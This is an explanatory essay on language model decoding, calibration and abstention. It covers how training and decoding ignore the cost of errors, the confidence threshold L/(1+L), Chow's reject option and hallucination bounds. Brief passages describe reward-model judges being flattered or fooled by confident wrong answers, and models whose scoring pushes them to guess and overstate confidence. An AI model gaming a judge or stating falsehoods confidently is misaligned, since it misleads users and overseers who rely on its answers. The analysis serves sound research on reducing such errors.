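# Making language model generation sensitive to the stakes of error

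## Likelihood, loss and how a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models to build an answer one small piece of text at a time, picking each piece according to the probabilities. Some of the answers are false, and how much that matters depends on the question. A wrong drug dose can kill, whereas a wrong expansion of an obscure acronym wastes a minute of the reader's time. The stakes of an answer are what somebody loses if it is wrong, compared with what they gain if it is right. A careful person adjusts to the stakes, for example by guessing freely in a pub quiz but looking things up in a pharmacy. Whether a language model can do the same depends on what its training optimises and how the trained model generates text.

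### Predicting the next token

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these step by step gives the probability of a whole text (the bar reads "given"):

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust its parameters to raise the probability it gives to the tokens that actually came next. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest of a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over all these tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave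 each one. This negative logarithm is 0.69 for a token given a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for one given 0.01. Minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising the probability of the whole corpus under the model, which is why statisticians call the procedure maximum likelihood.

The training objective gives every token equal weight, whatever it is about, so the digit in "maximum load 8 persons" counts as much as a digit in a football score. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the objective also has no term for truth, so a high probability means that a continuation is typical of the corpus. If many people have written the same false sentence, a well-trained model should give it a high probability.

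The objective is still a good one for getting honest probabilities, because the log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who reports 0.7 has an expected log penalty of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for reporting 0.5 and 0.76 for reporting 0.9. A naive score, equal to the probability the forecaster placed on the actual outcome, would reward exaggeration. For the same event, reporting q would give an expected score of 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q is 1.

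A related property is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match frequencies. Of the claims a calibrated model states with 80% confidence, 80% are true. Calibration is weaker than knowledge. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Cross-entropy training pushes towards calibration, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a short argument for why in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If a model's probabilities for the texts above some probability cut-off were too high or too low overall, rescaling them would lower the loss, so a training run that has reached a minimum should have little of this error left.

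Pretraining calibrates a model on the event "this token comes next", and Aboulalaâ stresses that this calibration entails nothing about the event "this statement is true". A fluent falsehood can be a very likely continuation. When a model gives one as its answer, the result is a hallucination, which Kalai and colleagues define as a plausible, confidently stated falsehood. They asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for and got three different wrong expansions. Their definition covers invented safety limits as well as invented acronym expansions.

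### From probabilities to one text

Suppose somebody asks a model how many people a lift can carry, and the model gives 12 a probability of 0.40, 10 a probability of 0.35 and 8 a probability of 0.25. Overstating the capacity is far worse than understating it, since overstating it invites people to overload the lift and understating it makes a few of them wait. The probabilities don't reflect this difference, even if they are calibrated about lifts as well as about tokens, so that the capacity really is 12 in 40% of many such cases.

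A language model produces a probability distribution over possible outputs. Getting an answer from it requires a decision rule, which *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) describes as a mapping from the distribution to one output. This step is usually called decoding.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which may not produce the most probable text. If one opening token has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.4, the pair has a probability of 0.24. Another opening token with a probability of 0.4 and a continuation of 0.9 gives 0.36, but greedy decoding misses this pair because it has already chosen the first opening. Beam search partly corrects this by keeping the few most probable partial texts at each step. It aims to find the mode, the single most probable output under the model.

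Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Developers usually modify the probabilities first. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a T below 1 favours the most probable tokens. Truncation removes the tail of unlikely tokens, keeping either a fixed number of top tokens (top-k) or the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, commonly 90 to 95% (top-p, or nucleus sampling). Even a small tail matters, because if implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the rest of the text will build on that mistake.

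For the lift, where the answer is one number, the rules work out as follows.

| Decoding rule | Output 12 | Output 10 | Output 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy choice, or the mode | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain sampling | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| Sampling from the top two | 53% | 47% | 0% |

All of these methods favour 12, and the adjustments favour it more than plain sampling does. Keeping only the top two answers removes 8, the only one that cannot overload the lift, while a top-p setting of 95% would keep all three. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives greedy choice and temperature sampling from a single objective that balances the model's token scores against a regularisation term, neither of which includes harm.

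The mode is an odd target for long texts anyway. If the top token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, a sampler will pick the top token at every step only about once in 38,000 tries, and the most probable texts tend to be short, bland or repetitive. According to Aboulalaâ, conversational systems had stopped using beam search by 2026 and normally sample with a temperature and nucleus truncation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set the default temperature in their developer interfaces to 1.0, and several leading models no longer accept any other setting.

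### Post-training

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

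Post-training normally begins with instruction tuning, which applies the same next-token loss to examples of questions with good answers. After that, developers train the model with rewards. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer these judges would prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to make answers with a high predicted reward more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs judged by an earlier DeepSeek model. The weak point of this method is the judge, which can be "flattered, padded, and fooled", according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training. A confident wrong answer may well beat a hesitant right one if the judge cannot check either.

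Developers don't need a learned judge when a program can check the answer. For mathematics, the DeepSeek team had the model put its final result in a fixed format and compared it with the known solution; for code, they ran the model's program against test cases. Training with this kind of reward raised the accuracy of the first version, R1-Zero, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right, not on how far off a wrong answer is or in which direction. Unless the developers add a rule for it, "I don't know" gets the same zero for accuracy as a wrong answer.

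Many public tests also score a wrong answer the same as no answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. The older model has the higher accuracy, but it made nearly three times as many errors. Some newer training recipes do teach models to abstain, or decline to answer. *K2-Horizon* reports training five specialist versions of its largest model by reinforcement learning, one of them for instruction following with abstention, and merging them into one model.

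The mathematics of this stage shows both a danger and an opening. Developers commonly maximise the expected reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the model they started with. The solution is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the reward in the lift example is 1 for a correct number and 0 otherwise, and the model cannot tell apart the cases in which 12, 10 and 8 are correct. The average reward for each answer is then its probability of being right. With β at 0.1, the formula changes the probabilities from 40, 35 and 25% to about 60, 32 and 8%. The model's output has become more certain although the model has learned nothing new about lifts. Developers can choose any number as the reward, so the same formula could include a heavier penalty for overstating the capacity.

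Experiments show the loss of calibration in real models. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, through training on verifiable rewards and found that its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 while its calibration worsened. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual queries. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.017 in the base model and 0.264 after post-training. According to research reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), asking a model to state its confidence in words recovers some of the calibration that its token probabilities have lost, though stated confidence also tends to be too high.

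### Belief and decision

How probable a claim is and what to say about it are separate matters, and only the second depends on costs. Decision theory keeps them apart with a loss function, a rule that gives each pair of answer and true state a cost. A utility function is the same thing with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. The expected loss of an answer a is its cost in each possible state s, weighted by the probability of that state:

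expected loss of a = Σₛ p(s) × loss(a, s)

The best answer is the one with the lowest expected loss. The p(s) are the belief and the loss function holds the stakes.

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) works with the simplest case, a choice between acting and holding back when some event may or may not be true, with separate losses for acting on a false alarm and for missing a real event. If the event has a probability of 0.3, a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 10, then acting has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and holding back has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3. Acting is therefore right even though the event is unlikely. If the two losses are swapped, the expected losses become 7 and 0.3, and holding back is right even though the believed probability is still 0.3. The same reasoning applies to abstention. The larger the loss from an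 error relative to the gain from a correct answer, the surer one has to be before answering.

The decoding rules above already imply a loss function. Aboulalaâ notes that choosing the mode is the best rule under 0–1 loss, which assigns zero loss to the right output and the same fixed loss to every other. Under that loss, answering 12 for a lift that holds 8 is exactly as bad as answering 8 for a lift that holds 12. For anyone responsible for a lift, overstating its capacity is the more serious error, and if the loss for overstating is enough larger than the loss for understating, 12 no longer has the lowest expected loss. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) attribute the known failures of both plain sampling and searching for the mode at least partly to this neglect of an output's utility.

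"Belief" here means a probability obtained from a model, either from its token probabilities or by asking it for a number, and implies nothing about an inner life. The term does not require perfect consistency either. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) argues that it can be useful to describe a system as having beliefs even if its choices do not exactly maximise any utility function. Experimenters can measure a model's beliefs and decisions separately. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses some prompts that ask for the probability of an event and others that ask for a yes-or-no decision and state how bad each kind of error would be. Comparing the answers helps show whether a bad decision came from a poor estimate or from poor use of a good one.

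The separation raises two questions. The first is whether developers can make generation sensitive to the stakes, given that somebody must first specify how bad each error would be and that post-training has often made the model's probabilities less reliable. The second is whether likelihood is the wrong objective, or whether it is a reasonable way to arrive at beliefs and the fault lies in how those beliefs are then used.

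## How the cost of an error sets the confidence needed to answer

How sure a system has to be before answering follows from a short calculation. Let a correct answer be worth 1 and abstention 0, and let a wrong answer cost L, the error penalty. An answer with a probability p of being correct then has an expected value of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L

Abstaining brings 0 for certain, so answering pays when this value is at least 0, which means when

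p ≥ L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. Equivalently, the model should answer when its odds of being right, p/(1 − p), are at least L to 1.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Expected value of an answer with p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |
| 99 | 0.99 | −19.0 |

An answer with p = 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1 of being correct, so it is worth giving only while L is below 4. When the threshold t is close to 1, a small increase makes it much stricter. Raising L from 9 to 99 raises t by only nine points, from 0.90 to 0.99, but lowers the tolerable error rate from one in ten to one in a hundred.

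Misjudging whether p is above the threshold t also causes a larger expected loss when L is high. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule to test whether models respond to stated penalties, and shows that the expected loss from a wrong decision is (1 + L) times the distance between p and t. With L = 1, answering when p is one percentage point below t has an expected loss of 0.02. With L = 99, the expected loss is 1, as much as a correct answer gains. High stakes therefore call for more accurate probabilities as well as higher ones, but post-training tends to make a model's probabilities less accurate.

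### Rewarding abstention instead of penalising errors

An examiner who wants to avoid negative marks can create the same incentive by giving 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then p, so answering is better than abstaining when p is above t. Kalai and colleagues show that each scheme is a rescaling of the other. If L = 3, then t = 0.75 and the scores are 1, 0.75 and 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each gives 0.25, 0 and −0.75, and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, the scores in the penalty scheme.

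Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that multiplying all costs by a positive constant changes only the unit of account, and adding a constant to all of them changes only the baseline, so neither changes which decision is best.

The two wordings are equivalent for a test-taker that maximises its expected score, but a person or a model might still react to them differently. Kalai and colleagues used the reward wording in their prompts because they considered it easier to understand, and a small comparison suggested that models performed similarly with either. Ordinary accuracy scoring is the case L = 0, in which any guess beats abstaining. Some newer tests give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error, which sets the threshold at 50% whatever the question is about.

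### Chow's reject option

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow derived a version of it in 1957, in a paper that appears in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow was working on machines that read numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Poor printing made some characters ambiguous, and the machine could reject a character instead of guessing. Chow assigned a loss to each outcome: w_c for a correct reading, w_r for a rejection and w_m for a misreading. The system with the lowest expected loss accepts the most probable character only if its probability is at least

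(w_m − w_r) / (w_m − w_c)

Setting w_c to −1 (a gain of 1), w_r to 0 and w_m to L turns this into L/(1 + L). Chow's general version allows a separate loss for every confusion, because reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. A clerk would presumably notice the asterisk but not the nine. When there are many possible answers and each mistake has a different loss, as with the lift capacities, the same principle leads to minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the output with the lowest expected loss.

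Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) relates the error rate of a system that can reject cases to its rejection rate. Later work usually sets the cost of an error to 1, of a rejection to c and of a correct answer to 0, so the system answers when its top probability exceeds the threshold t = 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the rejection cost as c(x), a function of the individual case x. This lets the threshold vary with the question, as sensitivity to stakes requires.

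For a yes-or-no question, the rule makes the system abstain over a middle range of probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. The system gives the same answer at 0.88 as at 0.96, so it doesn't need to know p exactly, only where p falls relative to the thresholds. At c = 0.5 it never needs to abstain, because one of the two answers always has a probability of at least one half. On an open question, even the best answer can be improbable. The best guess at a stranger's birthday has a probability of about 1 in 365, so even a small penalty for error makes abstaining the better choice.

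### Costs that differ from case to case

Elkan's paper is about cost-sensitive classification, which means choosing the class with the lowest expected cost even if another class is more probable. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one loses $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount.

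With these numbers, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 3.8%, but a $10 payment only if the probability is above about 40%. If the classifier gives both payments a 5% probability of fraud, the bank should refuse the $1,000 payment, even though it is 95% likely to be legitimate, and allow the $10 payment.

Elkan also recommends training a classifier on the data as they are and applying the costs of errors afterwards, to its estimated probabilities. A common alternative is to change the mix of training examples. If a classifier labels an example positive above a probability of 0.5 and the costs call for a threshold of 0.9, multiplying the number of negative examples by nine should produce the right threshold. Elkan argues that such rebalancing has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners. The case for applying costs after training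 is, if anything, stronger for language models, since one model serves people with very different stakes and nobody can retrain it for each question.

### When refusing has a price

So far abstaining has been free in the basic rule, but a person who gets no answer still has the problem they came with. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, a benchmark with a separate error penalty for each question, charge for needless refusals because the user may have to turn to customer support or another system. If refusing costs C, answering pays when p(1 + L) − L ≥ −C, which gives

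p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

With L = 9 and C = 2, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.7. If C is as large as L, the system should always answer. The threshold again follows Chow's formula from 1957, with w_r set to C.

C should cover only what the user loses compared with never having asked, such as time or a delay in treatment. It is easy to overestimate C by including the value of the lost correct answer, which the +1 for answering correctly already counts. This mistake would set C to 1 when refusing in fact costs nothing extra, and with L = 9 it would wrongly lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8. Elkan warns against the same kind of error in a well-known set of loan data, whose cost table counts forgone profit as a cost and so measures different outcomes from different baselines.

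### False alarms and missed emergencies

Wrong answers can also differ in cost. Suppose a model reads a description of chest pain and can either warn the user to seek help at once or reassure them. A false alarm costs 1, a missed emergency costs 20 and a correct response costs nothing. If the probability of an emergency is p, warning has an expected cost of 1 − p and reassuring has an expected cost of 20p. Warning is better when 20p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 5%).

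High stakes can thus be a reason to speak on weak evidence. This fits the original rule if the rule is applied to each statement separately. "You are fine" does harm if it is false, so it needs a confidence of 20/21, about 95%. "Get this checked now" does little harm if it is false, so it needs only 5%. A model trained to be more hesitant whenever the stakes are high could wrongly withhold the second statement.

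The 5% threshold holds only if false alarms continue to do little harm. In cases right at the threshold, a system that warns will be wrong 20 times for every emergency it catches, and users may start to ignore its warnings. If that raises the harm of a false alarm from 1 to 4, the threshold rises to 4/24, or about 17%.

A third option, such as passing the message to a nurse with a loss of 0.5, restores an uneven middle band. The system should reassure below 2.5%, refer the message to the nurse between 2.5% and 50%, and warn above 50%.

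*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) assumes that wrongly supporting a scientific claim is worse than wrongly refuting it, and that abstaining carries no penalty. Because correct verdicts earn no reward, a system could minimise its penalty by never answering. The paper prevents this by minimising errors subject to a constraint on coverage, the share of questions the system answers. Any penalty for errors needs to be balanced by something that encourages answering, such as a reward for correct answers, a penalty for abstaining or a minimum coverage.

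### Hard cases

Sometimes no safe default exists. If the system stays silent about chest pain, for example, the user may take that as reassurance. Chow's 1957 scheme for character recognition can handle such cases because it lets the loss from rejecting a character depend on what the character really was. Suppose silence carries a loss of 15 in an emergency and none otherwise, and a needless warning carries a loss of 1. The system should then warn rather than stay silent when the probability of an emergency is above 1/16, or about 6%. This is close to the 5% threshold for choosing a warning over reassurance. In such cases the system has to compare the expected losses of all its options, including silence, rather than abstain whenever it is unsure.

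Partly right answers cause a different problem. Kalai and colleagues describe their division into correct, incorrect and abstaining as deliberately simple, and point out that it leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess...". Suppose a long answer contains ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, and L = 3. Each claim passes the threshold of 0.75, but the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%, so the answer falls below the threshold if one false claim makes it wrong. Whoever sets the penalty therefore has to decide whether it applies to each claim or to the whole answer. A model can often do better by leaving out the claims it is least sure of than by giving or withholding the whole answer.

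Abdaljalil and colleagues use one language model to break a scientific claim into conditions that have to hold, and a second to check each condition against the evidence. The system labels a claim as supported only if the evidence backs every critical condition, and as refuted if the evidence contradicts even one. Its confidence score is less convincing because it depends on the critical condition with the clearest evidence. When a claim needs all of its conditions to be true, the one with the weakest evidence seems a better guide.

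Often nobody knows the costs. A question about a drug dose may come from a nurse or a novelist, and, as Kalai and colleagues observe, users rarely say how much confidence they need. If L is uncertain but unrelated to whether the answer is right, the expected value of answering depends only on the average of L. Suppose L has a 90% chance of being 1 and a 10% chance of being 99. The average is 10.8, so the small chance of high stakes raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.92. Averaging the two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.99, would give 0.55, which is much too low.

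A rough estimate of L is often enough, though. An answer with a 95% chance of being right breaks even at L = 19, so one only has to judge whether an error would be more or less than 19 times as bad as a correct answer is good.

When costs are unknown, a designer can also limit how often the system abstains. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that cost information is usually unavailable in practice, and describes a model by Pietraszek that keeps the rejection rate below a chosen value. A hospital may find it easier to say that its staff can review 50 cases a day than to assign a cost to each review. But Lei and colleagues prove that a fixed budget for handling refusals is equivalent to a penalty on each needless refusal, so choosing the budget implicitly chooses a value of C.

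The threshold changes again when the user can check the answer. If a check takes effort worth k and catches every error, a wrong answer wastes only that effort, and answering is worthwhile when p is at least k. With k = 0.1, a suggestion with a 10% chance of being right is worth making, however large L is. A programmer with good tests can therefore benefit from suggestions that are unlikely to be right. Imperfect checks help much less. If L = 99 and a check with the same k catches 90% of errors, the threshold falls only from 0.99 to about 0.92. The user also has to carry out the check, which a confident answer may discourage.

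Finally, the estimate of p may be wrong. Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, as *Abstaining Classification* notes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class, because the errors in the probabilities may differ between classes. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares this approach with correcting the probabilities in a worked example. A wrong answer costs 1, handing an item to a person costs c, and answering everything costs 0.306 per item. Correcting the confidence scores alone, or using a separate threshold for each group of items alone, saved up to 0.028 per item over a single threshold on the original scores. The gain is modest, but it shows that a developer can partly compensate for miscalibration by choosing thresholds on data with known answers.

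### How much data it takes to learn where to abstain

A system has to learn from examples which questions it can answer safely. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, works out how much data this takes for yes-or-no questions when all the training answers are correct. Jiang measures the shortfall from a perfect score, which is 1 for an abstention and K = 1 + L for an error. K is 4 at a threshold of 0.75, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. A system that never abstains has a shortfall of K times its error rate, so the data it needs to keep the shortfall at a given level grows roughly in proportion to K. Jiang asks how much of this extra data a system can do without if it is allowed to abstain.

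When t is at most 0.5, it removes nothing, because K is at most 2 and a coin-flip guess therefore has an expected shortfall of at most 1, which is no worse than abstaining. When t is above 0.5, the result depends on the kind of rule the system is meant to learn.

The easiest case is a single cut-off, such as an unknown dose above which a drug is unsafe. The system can answer "safe" up to the highest safe dose it has seen, and "unsafe" from the lowest unsafe dose it has seen. If it abstains between the two, it makes no errors, so the size of the penalty for errors doesn't matter, and the amount of data it needs does not grow with K.

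When the answer depends on a weighted sum of two or more features (a rule called a halfspace), the data requirement grows in proportion to K, and abstaining reduces it only by a constant factor. The difficulty comes from cases that look ordinary but might be exceptions. In the worst case, each has a probability of about 1 − t of being an exception, so the usual answer is correct with probability about t, the threshold at which answering and abstaining have the same expected penalty.

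Abstention helps most when the system has to learn a table of arbitrary facts with no pattern connecting them. It then reduces the shortfall by a factor of exactly K/2, which is 1, 2 and 5 at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and no kind of rule allows a larger reduction. If a fact was absent from training, the system can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. Guessing has an expected cost of K/2, whereas abstaining costs 1.

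These worst-case results for idealised learners don't predict how much data a particular language model needs, but they do suggest where high thresholds will be hard to meet. A stranger's birthday is close to the arbitrary-fact case, in which a system that recognises its ignorance can decline to answer. The question of whether a treatment is safe for a patient with several interacting conditions seems closer to the halfspace case, where raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 could take about ten times as much data for the same shortfall, even if the system abstains optimally.

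## Whether training on likelihood conflicts with truthfulness where errors are costly

The threshold rule needs a probability that an answer is correct, and a language model's probabilities come from training that does not account for how harmful an error would be. The argument that this training is at fault has four steps. Each has some merit, but several are not about likelihood. First, likelihood weighs a mistake by how common the text is. Second, training data are finite, so some facts stay unlearned, and a well-calibrated generator will make some false statements about them. Third, likely text is not necessarily true. Fourth, the tests that developers use to judge models reward guessing, so no later stage accounts for the harm of errors either.

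### Frequency and consequence

Halving the probability of a true statement raises its log loss by ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), whether the statement concerns the cast of a film or a dangerous drug interaction. The two differ only in how often the loss occurs. For questions c and the texts that answer them, the average loss is

average loss = constant + Σ_c μ(c) × KL(c)

μ(c) is the share of the training data in which question c appears. KL(c), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for the answers are from their frequencies in the data, and is zero when they agree. If the film question appears 10,000 times and the drug question 10 times, the same reduction in KL(c) counts 1,000 times as much for the film question.

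However, each KL(c) is lowest when the model matches the data, whatever its weight μ(c). A model with enough data and capacity would therefore get both questions right regardless of the weights. This is why *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) can use the same decomposition to explain how maximum likelihood promotes calibration, provided the training data represent the task. The weights matter when a model has to give up accuracy in one place to gain it in another, as every real model does to some extent.

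Frequency is also related to consequence, because writers repeat warnings about common dangers in leaflets, textbooks and news stories. The premise is strongest for facts that are both rare and dangerous, such as a drug interaction described in only a few case reports.

### What the data leave out

No corpus contains everything, and a model can't infer all of what is missing. It can learn grammar and spelling from patterns in other examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Alan Turing estimated how much a sample is missing from the share of items that appear in it exactly once, which approximates the probability that the next item will be new. If 20 of 100 birthday notices are about people who appear in no other notice, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next notice will be about somebody new.

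Search tools fill many of these gaps, but some remain because a search can fail and some birthdays are unlisted. But the premise applies to every learner with the same corpus, including one trained with a perfect measure of harm. A system that doesn't know an answer could decline to give one, so ignorance alone does not produce falsehoods. The argument therefore depends on showing that likelihood training makes a model answer even when it doesn't know.

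### Why a calibrated generator states falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues prove a result of this kind by comparing the tasks of generating and recognising valid text. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, of sizes |V| and |E|. The training text follows a distribution p that contains no errors. The model is another distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that a text sampled from it belongs to E.

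The recognition task is a test called "Is it valid?". Half of its items come from p and are therefore valid, and half are errors drawn evenly from E. The test uses the language model as a classifier, by labelling a text valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The share of items that it labels wrongly is err_iiv. The last quantity, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that p̂ and p give to the texts above the cut-off. The theorem is

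err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof treats the two sides of the cut-off separately. An error above the cut-off adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, because the test draws it with that probability, and more than twice as much to err, because the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Below the cut-off, the misclassified texts are the valid ones, and twice their contribution to err_iiv equals the probability that p gives to everything below the cut-off. The model must give this region the same probability, to within δ. Only a little of that probability, at most |V|/|E|, can fall on valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors.

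To illustrate the bound, suppose the texts state the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally often, and each person has one true date and 364 false ones. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates for each of the other 200 people. Each of those dates has a probability of 1/365,000, just under the cut-off of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects all 200 true statements. These are 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The model is calibrated, so δ is 0, and |V|/|E| is 1/364. By the theorem, the error rate must be at least 19.7%, and the actual rate is 19.9%.

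Suppose another model states only the 800 birthdays it has learned. It makes no errors. It also gives the texts above the cut-off a total probability of 1, where the data give them 0.8, so δ is 0.2 and the bound falls below zero. Likelihood training would never produce this model, because it gives zero probability to 200 statements that do occur, which makes its log loss infinite. This example is the strongest evidence for a conflict, because lowering the loss in it means producing more falsehoods.

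For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that needs no classifier. They assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from the possible answers and unrelated to the answers to other questions. "I don't know" also counts as valid and may appear in the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

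err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a calibrated pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. "About" covers a good deal here. With 100 million examples the bound is 18%, with a million it is under 8%, and with 10,000 it says nothing. No much higher bound is possible, since the paper also describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate.

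Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). The later result includes abstentions, which rules out the obvious remedy of adding "I don't know" to the corpus. A calibrated model would learn to say it about as often as the corpus does, but not necessarily when the model itself lacks the answer.

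Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple models that predict each item from the one before. They trained these on 10,000 film facts at a time and varied the share that appeared only once (the singleton rate). As this rate rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. That is half the increase the singleton rate alone would suggest, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper, so its referees were sympathetic, but the experiment is simple enough for others to repeat.

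Models can make errors even when their training data contain the relevant facts. Publications are mentioned repeatedly on web pages and in reference lists, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way of storing titles. They also give a clearer example, in which the data are complete but the model is too weak. A program that predicts each word from the previous two makes the same prediction after "completely out of" whether the sentence began with "She lost it" or "He lost it", so it gets "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. OpenAI's preprint of the same work reports that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

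### Criticisms of the theorem

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the 2024 version of the theory has no semantic notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, anything absent from Wikipedia is a hallucination. The theory also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has seen many sums can work out a new one.

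Under these assumptions, they show that calibration matters less than the title of the 2024 paper suggests. Let K be the largest possible number of facts and U the set of statements absent from the training data. Whether or not a model is calibrated, on average at least a fraction 1 − K/|U| of any probability it gives to statements in U falls on falsehoods. With one fact for every 365 unseen statements, that fraction is more than 99.7%. A model avoids these errors only by repeating its training data, so giving up calibration doesn't help a model that keeps making new statements at random.

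The result is less discouraging than it looks because this setting leaves out abstention. OpenAI's preprint describes a system that consists of a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This system never hallucinates, and it can answer sums that are not in its database. The preprint therefore says that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining.

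Long answers raise a different objection. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that a lack of knowledge cannot explain why models also make things up about subjects they know, or why one fabrication makes the next more likely. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, an unsupported claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. In a set of long factual answers, 63% of the smallest model's claims were unsupported at the start of a response, against 11% for the 32-billion-parameter model. By the end of the response, the rate had risen by 14% of its starting value in the smallest model and by 153% in the 32-billion-parameter model.

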